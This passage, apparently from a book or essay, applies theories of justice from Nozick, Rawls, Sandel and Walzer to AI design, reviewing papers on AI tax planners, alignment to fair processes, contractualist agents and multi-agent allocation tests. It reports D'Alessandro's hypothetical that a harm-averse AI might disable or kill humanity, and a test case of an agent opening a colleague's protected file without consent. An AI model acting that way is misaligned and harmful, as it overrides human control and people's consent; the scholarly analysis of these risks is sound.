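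Engineers call a decision problem Markovian if the present state contains everything that matters for what to do next. On Nozick's theory, a list of current holdings does not contain everything that matters. Alamdari and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *Remembering to Be Fair* about systems that serve several people in turn. Whether the next choice is fair often depends on earlier ones, so they study how a system can use memory to act fairly over time.

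A system that recorded who has received what could give the next dose of a scarce medicine to whoever missed the last one. But its record would show the same transfer of 4 whether Marc gave it to Lena or she stole it from him. To apply an entitlement theory, the system would also need a record of whether Marc consented.

Nozick's definition works one step at a time, so the system would not have to store the whole past. It could keep a ledger of what each person is entitled to and check each new transfer as it happens. After the gift, the ledger would show 14 and 6, which matches what Lena and Marc hold. After the theft it would still show 10 and 10, so the system would return 4 to Marc. The first entry is much harder to set, because if the designer copies today's holdings into the ledger, the system will treat anything stolen earlier as justly held.

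The designer could instead forbid the system to move anyone's money without that person's consent. The system can follow this rule without knowing the money's history, but the rule protects Lena just as well after the theft as after the gift. It stops the system from committing new wrongs and leaves old ones to the courts, which may be sensible where the courts work well.

### Tax rules that a machine keeps revising

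In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, which uses machine learning to set income tax rates in a simulated economy. Workers with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses, and they learn to do well for themselves. A planner learns which tax rates to set and can change them at the start of each tax period. One of its main objectives is equality multiplied by productivity. The researchers reported that the planner improved the trade-off between the two by 16 per cent compared with a leading formula from tax economics.

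That objective depends only on results, so Nozick would reject it whatever rates the planner chose. The planner can also change the rules whenever different ones would score higher, which is what Mack feared a government would do. This matters little to simulated workers, who can practise under new rates again and again, but it matters more to a person who trained as a surgeon under the old rates and can't start over. The simulated workers also learned to shift income between periods to reduce their tax, so a planner of this kind may have to keep adjusting its rules as people adapt to them.

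*LLM Economist* (Karten et al., 2025) replaces the simulated workers with language models playing people whose incomes and backgrounds are based on US census figures. More realistic workers may improve the planner's forecasts, but they do not determine how often it should change the rates. A designer who took Mack's complaint seriously could make the planner choose one schedule for ten years, or lower its score each time it changed the schedule. The fixed schedule is closer to Rawls's idea of public rules. Under the penalty, the planner would still decide when a gain was large enough to justify disrupting people's plans.

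### Whether rules make a machine safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that moral rules constraining a system's actions would also make it safe. They may seem to, since a machine that may never violate rights cannot kill people to raise a score. He calls a system morally aligned if plausible moral rules guide it and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, so a system could have either property without the other.

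The obvious remedy of letting the system follow any moral theory but forbidding it to cause serious harm runs into Nozick's problem about risk. If the designer permits acts below a certain level of risk, the system still needs a rule for cases where every option is above that level. If its only options are causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, it must choose the deaths, but a list of prohibitions alone forbids both without ranking them.

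D'Alessandro worries more about a milder and more popular rule, that harming people is much worse than failing to benefit them. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 60 units of good and 10 of bad. Creating that life scores 60 − 100, or −40, even if the person living it is very glad to be alive. A system applying this rule might conclude that nobody should have children.

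Such a system might only refuse to help people have them. But suppose it predicts that people will use it to create vast numbers of new beings, perhaps by settling other planets. D'Alessandro argues that if it aims to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might disable or kill humanity first.

Nozick's side constraints do not seem to lead there, because they would forbid the killing even if it prevented many later violations. It is also hard to see which of a happy child's rights her parents violate by having her. But D'Alessandro points out that several philosophers think people may commit a lesser wrong to keep themselves from committing greater ones later, so a small change in how the designer words a constraint could matter a great deal. When morality and safety conflict and the risk is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because people can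 usually reverse a precaution but not extinction.

### Agreements that a machine works out

The communitarian critique raises the question of whose values the objective expresses. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel 2025) answers with a proposal, developed with Geoff Keeling, that designers should align AI with principles that result from fair processes. Gabriel thinks it is not enough for a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. These standards give too little guidance in cases that involve several people, and they do not justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects.

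This is close to Rawls's later view, and Sandel's reply to Rawls also applies to it. People disagree about justice, so they will also disagree about which processes are fair. Existing methods do not obviously qualify as fair. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that three of these methods fail to give an AI system's answers political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality. The three methods are collecting opinions from the public, training models on people's ratings of answers, and training them on a written set of principles.

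A system could also try to work out what people would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define the ideal as the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Because such bargaining is rarely possible, they propose that the system choose among less demanding methods. It might simulate the bargaining when a decision is unusual or important, and otherwise apply a rule that normally gives the same answer.

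One measure they suggest for an agreement is the Nash product, which multiplies each person's gain over not cooperating. In the earlier example, A makes 10 alone, B makes 4, and together they make 20. If they take 13 and 7, each gains 3 and the product is 9. If they take 11 and 9, A gains 1 and B gains 5, so the product is 5. Splitting the gain equally gives the highest product, and it lets A keep the whole advantage of being able to do well alone.

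Rawls designed the veil to remove that kind of advantage. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version of the theory centred on impartial deliberation, which might remove it too. But Nozick would ask why A's ability to make 10 is a mere bargaining advantage and not the basis of a legitimate claim. The simulation cannot settle this, because its designer has to choose the starting point before the bargaining begins.

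Levine and colleagues tested their approach on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when nobody can reach the colleague who owns it. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. Models that reasoned only from rules often got these cases wrong. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right, but they wrote the most. Models that first decided which method to use wrote nearly as little as the rule-followers on the easy cases and were more accurate on the hard ones. The researchers labelled the right answers by asking what an ideal bargain would produce, so the test shows that models can reason this way, but not that the reasoning is correct.

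Nozick would probably object to opening the file, because the colleague might well have agreed but has not done so. The researchers also give an easier example, in which a town forbids noise after 10 p.m. but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that knows about their agreement has real consent. A cautious designer might let a system rely on imagined consent only for small intrusions that it can undo, and require it to tell the owner afterwards.

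Sandel would instead object that a simulated bargain starts from what each person already wants. He thinks people often discover what matters to them by deliberating with others, so a good prediction of what the neighbours want today could miss what they would want after talking it over.

### Local norms and richer accounts of value

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that a society has a common objective for AI to follow. In their view, people with different goals can live together because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which varies with the setting. A comedy writer's assistant may say things that a customer-service assistant should not. Leibo and colleagues call such judgments "thick", Walzer's word for judgments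 rich in local meaning. Their approach also fits his view that each good has its own proper rules.

Leibo and colleagues' account also shares the main weakness of Walzer's theory. They define norms by what people conventionally approve and disapprove of, so if a town's residents disapprove of women speaking at public meetings, women's silence is a norm there. They acknowledge that a sense of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. An AI system that ran the town's meetings by local norms would call only on men. To call on women too, it would need a standard from outside the town. Dworkin made the same point to Walzer about caste.

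Other researchers want AI systems to have a fuller record of what people value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this information gets lost as it passes through institutions. For example, a person wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily users and investors see quarterly revenue. A list of preferences cannot restore the lost information, because it does not distinguish a person who scrolls all evening out of compulsion from one who is glad to be there. Written principles are often too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

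Edelman and colleagues therefore want systems to record why people value things and how their values fit together. In one method, which draws on Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang, participants say how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method records what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

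People on opposite sides may agree about much of this, which is useful. But for some believers, "follow Biblical teachings" is itself the reason, and a method that treats it as a slogan and looks for a deeper reason will misreport what they think. Edelman and colleagues say their approach does not impose any particular vision of a good life, but Sandel's argument about abortion suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

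Their approach looks better suited to Sandel's example of the factory town, since a system that had learned what the residents valued about living there could take the loss of the town into account. Someone would still have to decide how many jobs elsewhere would justify that loss.

### Impartiality without an identity

Rich people who imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance are still influenced by a lifetime of being rich. A language model has no class, race or childhood to set aside, and it has learned from the writings of people who led very different lives. Neuman (2026) suggests in *Justice After Identity* that a model may therefore come closer to Rawls's chooser than a person can. A model might approach impartiality by combining many identities in a "view from everywhere", rather than by taking identities away as Rawls did.

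Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and sees several reasons to doubt it. Educated and well-connected people produce more of the text that models learn from, and companies train models to sound fair and inclusive. Models may therefore express the outlook of professionals in rich countries in neutral language. To check, Neuman proposes that researchers describe invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes and health, and then present the same facts with familiar racial or religious labels. They could also describe a society in which a historically dominant group is now the poorest. A model that followed Rawls would favour whichever group was worst off.

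The gap between Chinese and American models in Deck and colleagues' experiment is already some evidence against a single view from everywhere.

Neuman mentions Sandel's criticism of Rawls, from which we can infer how Sandel would respond to this use of language models. A model has no biography, so it is much nearer to an unencumbered self than any person is, and Sandel thinks such a self could not deliberate well about what matters. A model can repeat thousands of descriptions of caring for an ageing father without ever having had a father. Sandel would count that against it as a judge of what families owe each other.

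He would have a point about knowledge, since people learn some things about family life mainly by living it. But many human judges rule well on lives unlike their own, and the earlier example of the judge whose son comes before the court counts against both him and Neuman. Having children does not determine whether a judge is impartial, and a model with no identity may still be biased. It has no personal stake in the result, but Neuman warns that an AI agent with lasting goals and a role in an organisation could become an interested party. In that case, a veil would have to hide whether the chooser was human.

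Neuman argues that models should advise people rather than decide for them, and that a government cannot consult a community by asking a model what the community's members would say.

### Several objectives at once

Different theories of justice can lead to very different designs for the same system. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, show this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. They examine how its design would change under six conceptions of justice. On a market view, the program might put a price on liberty, as the American bail system already does. On a view based on need, it would have to account for what detention does to a person's job, home and relationships.

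They place Nozick under the market view, but before considering a price he would ask whether the state may detain people for crimes they have not committed. Paying for release does not settle that question. So even a designer who wants to include every theory has to interpret each one first.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports 600 simulated debates in which two AI agents negotiated how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing and surgery among eight patients. One agent received passages from a book on a theory of justice, such as Rawls's or Nozick's. The other either had no assigned theory or was instructed to favour patients who were white, male, young or rich. After three rounds, each agent gave a final allocation.

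The researchers scored the allocations in several ways. Their Rawlsian score is the share of needs met for the patient who did worst, so a score of 1 would mean every patient had every need met. The theories include prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and care ethics, which stresses dependence and vulnerability.

| Theory given to the first agent | First agent, with a neutral partner | First agent, with a biased partner | Biased partner |
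|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The prioritarian agent did better than the Rawlsian agent on the Rawlsian score and better than the utilitarian agent on the utilitarian score. The Rawlsian agent's biased partner ended with the lowest score of all. Evidently, giving a model a book about a theory does not ensure that it pursues the theory's goal.

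Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness can emerge from negotiation even when neither agent is fair alone. Their figures support this only weakly, because they score the two agents' final proposals separately. In one debate, the agents had 45 units of a medicine to share. They soon agreed on the beds, but their final proposals allocated 50 and 53 units of the medicine. The patient who did worst had half of their needs met under the first agent's opening plan and only a quarter at the end. The scores are also generous, because a need counts as met if the patient receives any amount of what they need.

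The treatment of Nozick is the weakest part of the study. Chaki and colleagues gave the libertarian agent passages from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, but their libertarian score measures how equally the patients' needs are met, which is an egalitarian end-state measure. A score based on entitlement would have depended on who owned the medicines and what the hospital had promised. The published results also contain no row for the libertarian agent, so readers cannot tell from the negotiations how Nozick's theory would fare against the others.

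### Letting communities choose their own rules

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick says he thinks no single kind of life could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Bobby Fischer. He therefore describes a framework for utopia in which people try out many ways of living together. Anyone may start or leave a community. A community may pool its members' incomes, ban private business or enforce a strict religious code, but the state may not impose any of this on everybody.

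He arrives at the framework through a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but everyone in it can leave for a world of their own making. If you created a world of yourself and a thousand servants, the servants would soon leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it would prefer another lasting world, and its members have reason to welcome you only if you bring them at least as much as you take.

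Nozick expects people to try many communities, leave the bad ones and improve the rest, rather than design the best one in advance. On this view, an AI system would have no objective for society as a whole. Different systems could help different communities follow their own rules, within limits that protected everyone's rights, including the right to leave. The framework also allows much of what communitarians value, since Sandel's fishing villagers could keep a way of life centred on their harbour without asking the rest of the country to adopt it.

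In Nozick's thought experiment, moving is free and everybody can picture the alternatives, but he accepts that the real world is different. A woman who gave her savings to a religious community, and whose whole family lives there, may have a right to leave but be unable to use it. If an AI system ran the community's bank, clinic and school, she might also lose her records and contacts if she left. A payment to people who leave would help, but if outsiders had to fund it, they would be paying the kind of tax that Nozick compares to forced labour.

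People who need more than they can contribute face a harder problem, because they may be free to leave any community but find none that will accept them. Some communities would surely take in a man with a severe disability out of kindness, but the framework does not require any of them to. Rawls's principles give him a claim on the institutions he lives under, whether or not anyone else benefits from his presence.

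Children do not choose their community. Nozick says they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but he recognizes that their parents may think it vital that they never hear of a freer community a hundred miles away, and he does not resolve the conflict. If parents may keep their children ignorant, the children will grow up with a right to leave that they do not know how to use. It seems better to require some education, and Taylor's argument about the social conditions of choice supports this. But then the framework has a social objective after all, that every child should grow up able to leave. This objective is much more modest than maximin and close to the guarantee of adequate means in Rawls's later work, but some communities will reject it and others will have to help pay for it.
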